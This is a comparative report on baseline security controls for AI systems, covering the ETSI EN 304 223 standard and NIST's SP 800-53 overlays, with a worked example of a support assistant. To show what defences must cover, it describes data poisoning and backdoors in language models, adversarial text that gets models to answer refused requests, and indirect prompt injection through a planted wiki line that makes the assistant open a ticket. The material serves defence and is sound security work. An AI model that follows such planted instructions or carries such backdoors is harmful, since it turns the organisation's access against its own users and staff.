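# Baseline security controls for AI systems, compared across published frameworks

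## What AI security frameworks protect and the five kinds of control

An AI security framework is a published, organised set of measures, called controls, for protecting AI systems against people who want to steal them, tamper with them or misuse their access to other systems. A control can be technical, like a password check, or organisational, like a rule about who approves a new model. A framework's baseline is the minimum set of controls for every system in its scope.

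AI systems are software, so ordinary computer security already covers much of what can go wrong with them. Separate frameworks exist because a model's behaviour comes from data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), an attack taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how attackers can change what a model does by changing what it learns from or what it reads. A firewall does little to stop either kind of attack. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*, a constantly edited guide from an open community of security practitioners, therefore tells organisations to extend their existing security programme to cover the assets and threats specific to AI.

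### An example system

Suppose a company downloads an open-weight language model, one whose developer has published its weights (the numbers learned in training). The company fine-tunes the model, or trains it a little further, on its own past support records and hosts it on rented cloud servers. It also connects the model to its internal documents through retrieval-augmented generation. When an employee asks a question, a search component finds relevant passages in manuals, wiki pages and emails and passes them to the model with the question. Finally, the company lets the assistant open service tickets, which are work requests for its IT staff.

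The assistant is a modest example of an agent, a system that takes actions as well as producing text, because it can open tickets. The company is both developer and operator, since it adapts the model and runs it. The firm that trained the original model is also a developer, and the company may have no contract with that firm.

### The assets

| Asset | What it comprises | In the example system |
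|---|---|---|
| Training data | Everything the model learns from, including fine-tuning data | Past support records, plus the original developer's data, which the company probably cannot inspect |
| Model weights | The learned numbers; whoever copies them has the model | The public weights and the company's fine-tuned version |
| Code | Training scripts, libraries and the application around the model | The search component, the link to the ticket system, open-source packages |
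| Prompts and configuration | Standing instructions to the model, and its settings | An instruction to answer only from company documents |
| Retrieved documents | Text that the system fetches while it runs | Manuals, wiki pages, emails |
| Credentials | Passwords and keys that let one program into another | The key to the ticket system |
| Compute | The processors and machines for training and running the model | Rented cloud servers |
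| Connected tools | Functions that the model can set in motion | The ticket system |

Published frameworks differ in what they list as needing protection. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, lists four elements: environment, platform, model and data. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide from the American research institute RAND, includes human talent among a system's inputs, which makes sense for a laboratory whose researchers have knowledge that isn't written down. OWASP AI Exchange also counts the model's input and output as assets. An employee's question can be confidential, and a model's answer can carry an attack on the program that receives it.

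Where an organisation gets its model determines how many of these assets it has to protect itself. OWASP AI Exchange gives the customer of a hosted model responsibility for its own application, prompts, retrieved data and tool permissions. An organisation that runs an outside model on its own servers is also responsible for patching, isolation and the integrity of the model files. If it trains or adapts a model, it is also responsible for the training data, the training pipeline and the decision to release the model.

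### The attacks

Data poisoning means planting data in a training set to change how the resulting model behaves. Large models are vulnerable to it because their developers gather text from all over the web. Some datasets are distributed only as lists of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker could buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. The planted text can install a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a chosen word or phrase appears. A fairly small share of the data may be enough. An attacker can also publish a ready-made model that already contains a backdoor. Researchers have found that such backdoors can survive later fine-tuning, so developers who build on somebody else's weights may inherit them.

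An intruder who reaches the server can quickly copy a model's weights like any other file. An outsider can try the slower method of model extraction, which means sending the model a great many queries and trying to reconstruct it from the answers. Vassilev and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that exact extraction is impossible and that even a functionally equivalent copy is computationally prohibitive, but they also cite an attack that recovered the internal dimensions and one layer of commercial language models through queries alone. In the example system, only the fine-tuned weights are worth stealing, since anyone can download the original model. However, its availability also lets attackers prepare attacks against a similar model on their own machines without anyone noticing.

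An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered, often too slightly for a person to see, to make the model get it wrong. Researchers have made image classifiers label stop signs as speed limit signs. The counterpart for language models is a string of text, found by automated search, that gets a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. Filtering out such inputs beforehand is also difficult, at least for classifiers. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof by the computer scientist Florian Tramèr that detecting adversarial examples is equivalent to building a classifier that resists them, which is itself very hard.

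Prompt injection is text that a model receives as data but follows as an instruction. It works because language models take in data and instructions through the same channel. In the direct form, the user types the text. In the indirect form, the attacker plants it in a web page, email or document that the system will later fetch, without using the system directly. Someone who can edit a company's wiki could add a line telling the assistant to open a ticket for a password reset, and the assistant might do so the next time it retrieves that page to answer a question. Vassilev and colleagues compare the flaw to SQL injection, in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, but there is no equivalent fix for language models yet.

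Attackers can extract training data because models memorise some of it. An attacker supplies the beginning of a passage and lets the model finish it. Vassilev and colleagues report that email addresses have been extracted from certain models at rates above 8%, although the models sometimes attached them to the wrong people. An attacker who already knows more can extract more. Because of this risk, Kressel and colleagues say that if a model has changed after exposure to sensitive information, its owner should treat the model itself as sensitive.

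A software supply chain compromise reaches a system through something its builders took from outside, such as a code library, a dataset or a model. Training a large language model is expensive, so most organisations run one that somebody else made, and Kressel and colleagues think these organisations have "little or no method" of determining the risk. Scanners can search a library for known flaws and catch some problems in model files, but detecting a backdoor in the weights requires different methods, which are still at the research stage.

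Cryptographers can prove that some of their algorithms are secure under stated conditions, but nobody has comparable proofs for the machine-learning algorithms in wide use. Vassilev and colleagues describe most defences for these algorithms as empirical, meaning that people adopt them because they seem to work. If no defence of the model itself is certain, a baseline also needs controls that limit the damage when that defence fails.

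### The five kinds of control

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard from one of Europe's official standards bodies, contains an example of each of the five kinds of control.

Access control determines which people, programs and AI agents may reach which data, models and functions. ETSI requires developers and operators to give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function (the principle of least privilege), and to assess the risk of granting them. For example, a program that opens tickets doesn't need permission to delete them. The control works best when the receiving system enforces the limit, because the limit then holds even if an attacker has manipulated the model. A prompt instruction that forbids deletion gives much weaker protection, since prompt injection can override it.

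Infrastructure hardening reduces the ways an attacker can get into the machines, networks and pipelines used to build and run an AI system. The ETSI standard requires developers to keep separate environments for development and tuning, and allows non-public training data only in those environments. An intruder who breaks into the live service then finds no training set to copy, though the model may have memorised parts of it.

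Model integrity is assurance that nobody has tampered with a model or the data behind it. A developer that gives model components to others has to publish cryptographic hashes for them. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file changes, so recipients can check that their download matches what the developer released. This check can't detect a backdoor introduced during the model's original training, because the released file already contains it.

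Input and output controls check what enters a model and what its output may reveal or trigger. ETSI requires data and inputs to be sanitised, meaning cleaned and validated to remove errors and malicious content. An application can also encode the model's text so that a browser displays it instead of running it as code. Many filters for language models are themselves language models. Vassilev and colleagues warn that attackers can fool these filters too, and that a filter may fail on the same inputs as the model it guards.

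Governance covers assigned responsibility, policy, risk assessment, documentation, training and audit. For example, the ETSI standard requires an organisation's security training to include AI, with content that fits each person's role. Training stops few attacks by itself, but it makes staff more likely to notice when an agent's permissions have grown too wide. Clear responsibility means they know who can reduce those permissions.

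The five kinds of control overlap. For example, a cap on how many queries a customer can send slows model extraction, and it could reasonably be classed as access control, hardening or input control.

Monitoring and supply-chain security each involve more than one kind of control. Useful logs record logins, network traffic, changes to model files, prompts and outputs, and someone must be assigned to read them. Supply-chain security includes hashes for downloaded models, isolation for untrusted code and a documented reason for choosing a poorly documented component. RAND maps fifteen families of control to four phases of a system's life: design, development, deployment and operation. Supply-chain security and logging appear in all four, while runtime monitoring appears only in deployment and operation, when there is a live system to monitor.

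### Types of framework and the force of their wording

A management-system standard sets out how an organisation should run its security: who is responsible, how to assess risks and choose controls, and how to audit and correct the result. ISO/IEC 27001 does this for information security in general. A control catalogue is a long list of controls from which organisations select. Kressel and colleagues explain that US federal agencies generally follow a NIST risk-management process that has them implement controls from NIST's catalogue, Special Publication 800-53. Selecting well from a catalogue takes time and expertise. An overlay reduces this work by picking controls from an existing catalogue and adapting them to one kind of system.

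Practitioner guidance is voluntary advice for the people who build and defend systems. It can go into more technical detail than a standard and change much faster. A legal requirement binds everyone in its scope and can also require a different kind of evidence. OWASP AI Exchange contrasts ISO/IEC 27001, which it calls control-focused, with the European Union's AI Act, which is more outcome-based. Under an outcome-based rule, having the expected controls in place may not be enough, and the organisation also needs evidence that they have reduced the risk sufficiently.

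The ETSI standard does not fit neatly into any of these types. Like a catalogue, it lists controls, but it sets them as a minimum for everyone in its scope rather than as options to choose from.

In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, according to definitions from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) that yannickmoy copied into a software project's discussion thread, *Review rules for MUST / SHOULD / SHALL usage*. ETSI allows requirements only in certain types of document, including European Standards and Technical Specifications. Its technical reports and guides must not use "shall". One provision can contain both verbs. For example, a developer that works with an outside provider shall carry out a due diligence assessment and should ensure that the provider follows the standard. A developer that carries out the assessment can therefore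 comply even if its provider does not follow the standard.

A "shall" requirement in a standard binds only organisations that claim to meet the standard or that a law or contract obliges to meet it. The requirement can still leave open how much work is needed. For example, ETSI says developers "shall put proportionate protections in place" where model weights could be confidential, and two companies could read "proportionate" very differently.

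## ETSI EN 304 223, the European baseline standard

ETSI's baseline standard, EN 304 223, began as British government guidance. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Guidelines for secure AI system development* in 2023, and the UK government published a voluntary Code of Practice for the cyber security of AI in January 2025. According to *A world first* (2026), an article in ETSI's magazine, the standard builds on these two documents, which drew feedback from hundreds of organisations and government departments in more than 20 countries.

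The government planned from the start to turn the Code into an international standard. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned a companion guide from John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at Kainos. His *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* already gives the number of the planned ETSI specification, TS 104 223. ETSI published that specification in April 2025 and its own *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (TR 104 128) in May.

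A European Standard has more weight than a Technical Specification, and ETSI needs the consent of national standards bodies to issue one. According to AI Standards Hub, a British information service, bodies such as the British Standards Institution (BSI) collect comments and vote. The process for EN 304 223 ran from 8 September to 8 December 2025, and ETSI adopted the standard on the last day. The process seems not to have changed the structure. ETSI (2025) announced the specification as 13 principles that expand to 72 trackable ones, and the European Standard also has 13 principles and 72 numbered provisions. Its definition of end-users still refers to "the voluntary Code", a phrase left over from the British original.

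### Phases, principles and roles

The standard covers five phases of an AI system, from design to end of life. A provision number such as 5.2.4-1.2 refers to the second sub-provision under the first provision of clause 5.2.4, which contains principle 8. In the table, a provision that contains both verbs counts under "shall".

| Phase | Principle | Mainly for | "Shall" | Only "should" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
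| Design | 1. Raise awareness of threats | Developers, operators, data custodians | 4 | 1 |
| Design | 2. Design for security | Developers, operators | 8 | 1 |
| Design | 3. Evaluate threats, manage risks | Developers, operators | 5 | 2 |
| Design | 4. Enable human responsibility | Developers, operators | 1 | 4 |
| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets | Developers, operators, data custodians | 6 | 1 |
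| Development | 6. Secure the infrastructure | Developers, operators | 5 | 1 |
| Development | 7. Secure the supply chain | Developers, operators, data custodians | 6 | 0 |
| Development | 8. Document data, models and prompts | Developers | 3 | 3 |
| Development | 9. Test and evaluate | Developers, operators | 2 | 4 |
| Deployment | 10. Communicate with end-users and affected entities | Not stated | 4 | 1 |
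| Maintenance | 11. Maintain updates and patches | Developers, operators | 2 | 2 |
| Maintenance | 12. Monitor behaviour | Developers, operators | 1 | 3 |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models | Developers, operators | 2 | 0 |

Besides developers and operators, the standard defines data custodians, who control data permissions and look after data integrity, and end-users, the employees and consumers who use the system. It confusingly defines the fifth group, affected entities, as people and technologies "not directly affected by AI systems". ETSI presumably means those that a system affects even though they don't use it.

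One organisation can have several roles. The company in the earlier example is a data custodian as well as a developer and operator, because it controls the support records and the wiki. Most of the 72 provisions therefore apply to it. Some developer provisions are "less applicable" to open-source models, but the standard doesn't identify them and leaves the details to the guide.

Of the 72 provisions, 49 contain a "shall" and 23 contain only a "should". The recommendations cluster in human oversight, testing and monitoring. For example, operators "shall" log system and user actions (5.4.2-1) but "should" analyse those logs for anomalies and security breaches (5.4.2-2), so an operator could comply without analysing them.

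### Requirements under each kind of control

Provision 5.2.2-1 requires developers and operators to evaluate their existing access controls and "identify appropriate measures" to secure models, data, pipelines and APIs, the interfaces through which programs call one another. They must also protect sensitive data against unauthorised access (5.2.1-4), and operators must apply controls to the risks they have found, taking account of cost and their own tolerance for risk (5.1.3-1.3). No provision mentions passwords, multi-factor authentication or encryption, so an assessor can check that a company has considered access control but has no fixed level of protection to measure it against.

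The wording is vague because the standard has to fit very different organisations. Sotiropoulos's guide covers a small shop whose chatbot answers questions about orders, a hospital whose chatbot gives general health advice, and a technology company that sells access to its own large model. Measures strict enough for the technology company would probably be absurd for the shop. Sotiropoulos reads even the word "regularly" as anything from continuous checks for high-risk systems to annual checks for low-risk ones.

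The provisions on infrastructure are more definite. A developer that offers an API to outsiders shall apply controls against attacks through it, such as a limit on how fast customers can send queries (5.2.2-2). The rule on separate development environments (5.2.2-3) requires the example company to keep its support records off the server that answers employees' questions. The rule gives less protection to the manuals and emails the assistant searches, because the live system must be able to reach them. The standard has no provision specifically for retrieved documents.

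Developers and operators shall also publish a policy on how outsiders can report vulnerabilities (5.2.2-4), and write and test plans for incidents and recovery (5.2.2-5). The ability to restore a "known good state" is only recommended, with a "should" (5.2.1-3.1), although it's hard to see how a recovery plan would be useful without it. Last week's backup may be enough to restore an ordinary server, but after data poisoning last week's model may be poisoned too, so the operator has to work out which version came before the planted data.

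Controls on inputs and outputs are the thinnest part of the standard. Developers, operators and data custodians shall check and sanitise data and inputs "when designing the model", and again when they revise it in response to user feedback or continuous learning (5.2.1-4.1). That wording fits training data better than a user's prompt to a running assistant. (The provision also refers to clause 5.2.2 for rules on open source, but that clause contains none.) Developers and operators shall also ensure that systems withstand adversarial attacks and unexpected inputs (5.1.2-2). This requirement covers live use but specifies no method.

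The introduction to ETSI EN 304 223 lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that distinguish AI from other software, but no provision names it. Under the standard, developers should evaluate whether a model's answers let users reverse engineer its non-public parts (5.2.5-4) or gain unintended influence over the system (5.2.5-4.1). Both provisions involve testing the model rather than filtering each answer.

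Two design provisions probably do more against prompt injection. The first applies least privilege to an AI system's access to other systems (5.1.2-6), and the second requires developers to manage the risk of unused functions (5.1.3-1.2). ETSI's example of the second is a model that accepts several kinds of input in a system that needs only one. If the support assistant only needs to read text, leaving image input on gives an attacker another place to hide instructions.

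Many of the remaining provisions cover governance. When deciding whether to build an AI system, an organisation shall document the problem the system is meant to solve and the security risks (5.1.2-1). It shall keep an inventory of its assets and how they depend on one another (5.2.1-1). An operator that chooses a poorly documented model shall justify the choice in writing (5.2.3-2) and share that justification with end-users (5.2.3-2.2).

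Some duties pass from one party in the supply chain to the next. If a developer can't resolve a threat, it shall inform operators, who shall inform end-users (5.1.3-2). For prompt injection, the company would warn its employees that text in a wiki page can manipulate the assistant. The step from developer to operator is the least reliable, since the firm behind a freely downloadable model may not know who its operators are.

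Provision 5.5.1-2 requires an organisation retiring a system to involve the data custodians and securely delete "applicable data and configuration details". The heading of principle 13 covers models as well as data, but this provision doesn't list model weights. Fine-tuned weights may have memorised some of the support records, so a company that deleted the records but kept the weights could still hold some of their contents.

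### Verifying a model file

Provision 5.2.4-1.2, which obliges developers to publish hashes of the model components they share, is probably the most concrete technical requirement in the standard. It leaves the choice of hash function open. A common one is SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Write H for the function and M for the finished model file. The check then has four steps:

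1. The developer computes h = H(M) and publishes h.
2. The company downloads a file M′, which may or may not be identical to M.
3. The company computes H(M′) on its own machine.
4. If H(M′) equals h, the company accepts the file. Otherwise it discards it.

An attacker who wants an altered file with the same SHA-256 hash as the original has no known method much better than trying about 2²⁵⁶ files. A dishonest employee of the developer has an easier task, because he can prepare both a clean model for the reviewers and a backdoored one to swap in later. Finding two such files with the same hash takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, which is still far out of reach. With the older MD5 function, however, researchers can produce such pairs on an ordinary computer. A developer that published MD5 hashes would arguably still satisfy the provision's wording.

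The larger weakness is that the company may get h from the same web page as the download. An attacker who takes over the page can then replace both, and the check will pass. ETSI says the hashes are meant to let others verify the "authenticity" of the components, but a hash alone can't do that because it only shows that two files are the same.

A digital signature closes most of this gap. The developer generates a pair of keys, keeps the private key secret, and publishes the public key.

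1. The developer computes h = H(M) and then a signature s = Sign(private key, h).
2. It publishes the file together with s.
3. The company computes h′ = H(M′) from its download and runs Verify(public key, h′, s).
4. The verification succeeds only if somebody used the private key to sign exactly that hash.

An attacker who takes over the download page can still replace the file, but can't produce a valid signature for the replacement without the private key. The company has to be sure it has the right public key. It can get the key through a separate channel, or rely on a certificate in which a third party confirms whose key it is. Anyone who steals the private key can sign anything, so the developer also needs a way to announce that a key is no longer valid.

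EN 304 223 requires developers, operators and data custodians to have processes and tools to "track, authenticate, manage version control and secure" their assets (5.2.1-2). Signing the assets would be an obvious way to do part of this, but the standard doesn't require it.

A language model usually comes as several files: the weights in a number of parts, the settings, and the table used to split text into units the model can process. A hash of the weights alone would not reveal tampering with the other files, so the developer can list every file with its hash and sign the list. If someone then alters, removes or adds a file, the download will no longer match the list.

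Fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore the hash, so the original developer's hash is useful to the example company only until training starts. After that, the company has to compute its own. It should repeat the check whenever a server loads the model, since an intruder could alter the file months after the download. Provision 5.2.4-1.2 doesn't cover this internal check, because it applies only to components that a developer gives to others.

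A valid signature shows that the holder of a key signed this file and that nobody has changed it since. Like a hash, it doesn't show that the model is clean. If a developer unknowingly trains on planted text, it will sign the poisoned weights, and every later signature check will succeed.

The standard's main defence here is to require developers and operators to re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use (5.2.3-3). This may catch a model that is generally worse than its documentation claims. A backdoor is much harder to catch because the test questions are unlikely to contain its trigger phrase.

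### Tracing the training data

According to Provision 5.2.4-2, poisoned data is likely to be discovered after training, "if at all". Developers who use public data shall therefore document how they obtained it, where it came from and how they use it in the model. The records should include at least the source, such as the web page's address, and the date and time of collection (5.2.4-2.1).

The collection time matters because the domain-buying attack relies on web domains changing hands. Suppose researchers report that an attacker controlled a domain from 3 March to 20 April. A developer with full records can check when it collected pages from that domain. If it collected them in February, the attack probably missed it. If it collected them in late March, it knows which pages to inspect and which models it trained on them. It can then go back to a version from before the collection, or remove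 the pages and retrain.

The mandatory part of the provision doesn't guarantee any of this. A developer could meet it by documenting that its data came from a named public web crawl, without recording individual pages. The provision only recommends, with a "should", recording the details that make the search possible. Even complete records show only that a model was trained on the planted text, not whether the text changed its behaviour. The developer also needs to have kept the text, or at least a hash of it, to know what the page contained on the day of collection, and the standard's minimum doesn't require this.

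Downstream operators depend on what the developer chooses to share. The standard requires developers to keep an audit trail of their system design and maintenance plans, but only recommends that they make the documentation available to operators and data custodians (5.2.4-1). The example company may learn from the news that attackers poisoned a popular dataset and have no way to find out whether its model was trained on it.

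### Logging changes to prompts

An intruder or a careless administrator can change an assistant's behaviour without changing the model's weights, for example by deleting the instruction to answer only from company documents. The hash of the model file would not reveal this change. Developers should keep an audit log of changes to system prompts (the standing instructions to a model) and to other configuration that affects how the system works (5.2.4-3). An investigator can then compare the date when the assistant began to misbehave with the date of the last edit.

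Provision 5.1.2-3 requires developers to create an audit trail that includes the "lifecycle management" of models, datasets and prompts. It's difficult to document a prompt's lifecycle without recording when somebody changed it, so this provision seems to require most of what a later one only recommends, a log of prompt changes. An organisation that wants to be safe would treat the log as mandatory. The standard doesn't specify what an entry should contain. To be useful in an investigation, an entry would need at least the old text, the new text, the time and the account that made the change, and the log would have to be stored where that account can't edit it.

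### Assessing conformity

EN 304 223 refers to a companion document, TS 104 216, for guidance on evaluating and validating AI systems against its provisions. It does so in the present tense, but in January 2026 *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, a notice from the British trade association techUK, described the document as still in development. ETSI's May 2026 magazine article covers the implementation guide and several mappings to other frameworks but doesn't mention TS 104 216. Sotiropoulos left conformity checks out of his guide on the grounds that standards bodies have their own process for writing them, though he expects the guide to help people draw up test plans.

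The missing document matters because some provisions are much harder to check than others. Anyone can check whether a developer has published a hash and whether it matches the file, but whether an assessment was "thorough" (5.1.2-1) is a matter of judgement. Nobody could confirm that a system will "withstand adversarial AI attacks" (5.1.2-2), given the state of the defences, and ETSI concedes in 5.1.3-4 that a higher level of risk remains in AI systems even with controls in place. Assessors will have to accept something less, such as evidence of competent testing, and without a common method they could easily disagree about what is sufficient.

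ETSI (2026) introduced a more general method, TS 104 008, in January 2026 for continuously auditing systems that change too often for periodic audits. As Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* (2026) explains, an organisation first collects the requirements that apply to its system from laws, standards, contracts or its own policies. It then translates them into metrics with thresholds that software can track. Assessments start on a schedule or after an event, such as a model update or a shift in the data, and compare logs, test results and other evidence with the thresholds. The provider can review the results itself or give outside auditors access to them.

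For EN 304 223, the method could use a metric such as the share of model files whose hash matches the approved list each time a server loads them, with a threshold of 100%. It would suit the provisions on hashes, logs and inventories, but would help less with those that depend on judgement, including much of the design phase.

Assessment firms are launching AI assurance schemes without waiting for TS 104 216. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes three schemes from October 2026. One prepares biometric systems for assessment under the EU's AI Act, and another certifies risk management based on two documents from NIST and ISO. The third, for language-model applications, can measure correctness, factual consistency, relevance, toxicity and the quality of summaries. A good result on these measures would give a buyer little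 evidence of whether the operator meets a security baseline.

### Adoption by late 2026

National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse EN 304 223 and to withdraw any conflicting national standard. Several acted early. The Estonian catalogue lists the ETSI standard as valid from 31 December 2025, and the Slovenian body published its edition on 6 January 2026. Spain endorsed the text the same month, according to AI Standards Hub. Serbia published its version on 31 March.

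These dates are weak evidence of how many companies follow the standard. A national body that adopts a European Standard adds it to its catalogue, but this doesn't oblige any company to follow it. According to techUK, the UK government now wants to raise awareness of the standard and broaden its use in industry, presumably for this reason. ETSI also encourages adoption outside Europe, and has mapped the provisions to Singapore's AI security guidelines and to a NIST profile on AI and cyber security.

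ETSI also says the standard supports the cyber security provisions of the EU's AI Act, although another committee is writing a separate standard on the cyber security of AI systems. DIN, the German standards body, lists that draft as *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026). The public comment period for the draft ended on 15 July 2026.

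## NIST's control overlays for AI systems

Special Publication (SP) 800-53, the NIST control catalogue that US federal agencies use, applies to computer systems of every kind, not only AI. It groups its controls into twenty families, such as access control (AC), configuration management (CM) and supply chain risk management (SR).

Each control has a requirement and a discussion that explains it. Some requirements contain blanks, which NIST calls organisation-defined parameters. In RA-05, the control on vulnerability scanning, each organisation fills in how often it scans. Many controls have enhancements, which add to the basic requirement and carry a second number in brackets. SC-07 protects a network's boundary, and SC-07(10) adds measures to stop anyone from smuggling data out.

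A companion publication, SP 800-53B, sets baselines for systems of low, moderate and high impact. An agency assesses how much harm a breach could do, takes the matching baseline and tailors it, or adapts the controls to its own system. An overlay tailors the controls in advance for a whole class of systems. Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025) explained in a NIST presentation, *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI*, that an overlay can add, change or remove controls and fill in values the controls leave blank. Anyone can write an overlay, and the SL5 standard for protecting frontier model weights is also an SP 800-53 overlay.

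### The overlay project

NIST launched its AI overlay project with a concept paper on 14 August 2025. The idea came from feedback at a workshop on AI and cyber security, according to *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, a NIST bulletin to participants. Pillitteri and Vassilev complained that existing guidelines "are often very high-level" and wanted guidelines that assessors could apply consistently. They expected most controls for AI systems to resemble those for other software, so agencies could reuse much of what they already have.

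The project has five use cases, and NIST plans to cover them in four volumes plus an overview, IR 8605.

| Use case | Planned volume | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Using and fine-tuning predictive AI | IR 8605A | Annotated outline (January 2026) |
| Adapting and using generative AI | IR 8605B | No published draft |
| Security controls for AI developers | IR 8605C | No published draft |
| Using a single AI agent | IR 8605D | No published draft |
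| Using several agents together | IR 8605D | No published draft |

Predictive AI learns from past data to forecast outcomes or classify cases. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* gives credit underwriting and job application screening as examples. For the agent use cases, ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes Guide for AI Security Control Overlays* mentions an "enterprise copilot" that creates calendar entries and handles other routine work.

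NIST originally hoped to issue a first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In the January outline, NIST (2026) moved the target for the overview and the predictive volume to between April and June 2026. Late in the year, the project's web page still offered only the concept paper and the outline. No overlay in the series therefore exists as a full public draft, and four of the five use cases don't have an outline. The company with the support assistant would need the generative and single-agent overlays, so it has nothing to use yet. NIST plans to finish the series in 2027, if it has the resources.

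On 20 October 2026 NIST renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). An executive order of 29 September had told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* explains that documents issued before the change keep their wording, so it helps to search for the project under both names. The five use cases did not change.

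### The predictive AI outline

The outline covers two business workflows. In one, a model reads sensor data from machinery, predicts failures and creates work orders for repairs. In the other, a model scans CVs and predicts which candidates will succeed. Each workflow has two versions, one with the model hosted on the organisation's own machines and one with it hosted by an outside provider.

NIST starts with the attacks in the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues and maps them to SP 800-53 controls. It then marks the controls that an organisation should already have and tailors the selection to the workflow. NIST assumes that the organisation has a working security programme and has implemented the whole moderate baseline. This keeps the overlay short, but a small firm without such a programme would get only the controls that supplement a baseline it hasn't implemented. NIST asked for comments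 on the assumption and says it will revisit it.

Eleven controls have draft text and another 48 are only listed. Six of the eleven are outside the moderate baseline, so selecting them adds to what the baseline requires. The organisation should already have the other five, and for these NIST mostly explains how they apply to AI. None of the eleven entries changes the wording of a requirement, and only RA-05 fills in a parameter. Under it, an organisation should scan for vulnerabilities at deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals "based on risk assessment", which the organisation still has to choose.

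The added explanations are most useful where an ordinary control would miss part of an AI system. CM-02 requires a baseline configuration, an agreed record of how a system is set up. NIST says the record should include machine-learning libraries, data pipelines and model settings as well as servers. CM-04 requires organizations to analyse a change's impact before making the change. The outline extends this analysis to the model's behaviour, which a minor configuration change can alter significantly.

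The 48 controls without text include input validation (SI-10) and output filtering (SI-15). ETSI's standard covers this type of control in the least detail, so the missing text matters more here than for most of the other controls. The list also includes automatic voltage controls (PE-09(02)), which have no clear connection to an attack on hiring software.

NIST offers the overlays as a starting point and doesn't require organisations to use them. An agency could still make one binding on its own systems by writing the selected controls into its security plan.

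### The Cyber AI Profile

The Cyber AI Profile (NIST IR 8596) is more general than the overlays. It applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The Framework is a set of outcomes that an organisation should achieve, grouped under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. One outcome is that the organisation manages, enforces and reviews access permissions. An SP 800-53 control describes in more detail what the organisation should do to achieve such an outcome.

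NIST published the preliminary draft of its *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* on 16 December 2025. Its three focus areas are securing AI systems, using AI in cyber defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. According to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*, the draft discusses what each outcome means in each area and proposes a priority from 1 to 3. Only the first area is about protecting AI systems. A company that doesn't use AI might still need the third because its attackers use AI.

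A security manager could use the Profile to decide that access permissions need attention this year, and an overlay to decide which controls to apply to a particular model. Neither is finished yet. Comments on the Profile's preliminary draft closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST held three working sessions in April and May. NIST had planned to publish an initial public draft in 2026. In mid-November, the project page, now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments".

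### Least privilege, from catalogue to test

AC-06, least privilege, is the only access control with draft text in the outline. In the catalogue, it requires an organisation to allow users, and processes acting on their behalf, only the access necessary for their assigned tasks.

Most organisations assign access through roles. In role-based access control, an administrator gives a role such as "data engineer" permission to read sensor data, and everyone with that role can then read it. This saves setting permissions for each person. Over time, though, administrators tend to add permissions to a role because one member needs them, and the other members get them too.

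Least privilege means that an account's roles give it exactly the permissions its tasks need. When a permission is missing, some of the work fails and somebody complains. Assessors have to look for excess permissions because these don't stop anything from working, so nobody notices them.

In the outline's discussion, NIST applies this to "users, services, models, and pipelines". It suggests that organisations consider separate identities for training pipelines, inference services (the programs that run a trained model) and monitoring agents. Each service account (an account for a program rather than a person) would have access only to specific datasets, model files and computing resources. NIST also expects the permissions to change over the system's life.

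Because the catalogue already covers processes acting for users, the overlay doesn't widen AC-06 much. Its main value is in listing accounts that a security team might otherwise overlook. For the predictive maintenance system, the accounts could look like this:

| Account | Access it needs | Attempt that should fail |
|---|---|---|
| Training pipeline | Read past sensor data, save new model versions | Creating a work order |
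| Inference service | Read current sensor data and the approved model, create work orders | Overwriting the model |
| Monitoring agent | Read predictions and logs | Editing the logs |

If the training pipeline and the inference service share one account, that account must have every permission that either of them needs. The inference service can then overwrite the model, although it only reads it. An attacker who breaks into that service could replace the model with a poisoned one.

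NIST only asks organisations to "consider" separate identities, and it does so in a discussion, which isn't a requirement. However, when programs that share an account need different access, at least one of them has more access than its task needs. An assessor could therefore object to the shared account under the original wording of AC-06, without any overlay.

The outline contains no test procedures for AI. Pillitteri and Vassilev say that assessors can reuse SP 800-53A, NIST's existing assessment guide, which has three methods: examining documents and settings, interviewing staff, and testing mechanisms. An assessment of the maintenance system could go as follows:

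1. The assessor exports the permissions of every account and compares them with a list of its tasks. Any extra permission needs a documented reason.
2. She asks the engineers who approved each permission, when they last reviewed it, and what happens to an account when a pipeline closes.
3. In a test environment, she uses the inference service's credentials to try to overwrite the model file. The system should refuse, and the log should record the attempt.
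4. She compares the permissions with several months of logs to find any that no program has used.

The comparison with the logs needs care, because a pipeline that retrains the model once a year will look unused for eleven months. The overwriting attempt gives the clearest evidence, since it either succeeds or fails. But one refusal is little evidence about the other accounts, so the assessor has to choose which combinations to try.

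If an outside provider hosts the model, the assessor can usually test only part of the system. Kressel and colleagues say that controls on AI services are typically "hybrid", with some parts inherited from the provider and the rest left to the customer. For example, the customer can limit who sends queries to the model, but only the provider can limit which of its employees can copy the weights. Before the assessment, the parties have to settle who is responsible for each part, or each may assume that the other is.

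### Why AI agents strain the scheme

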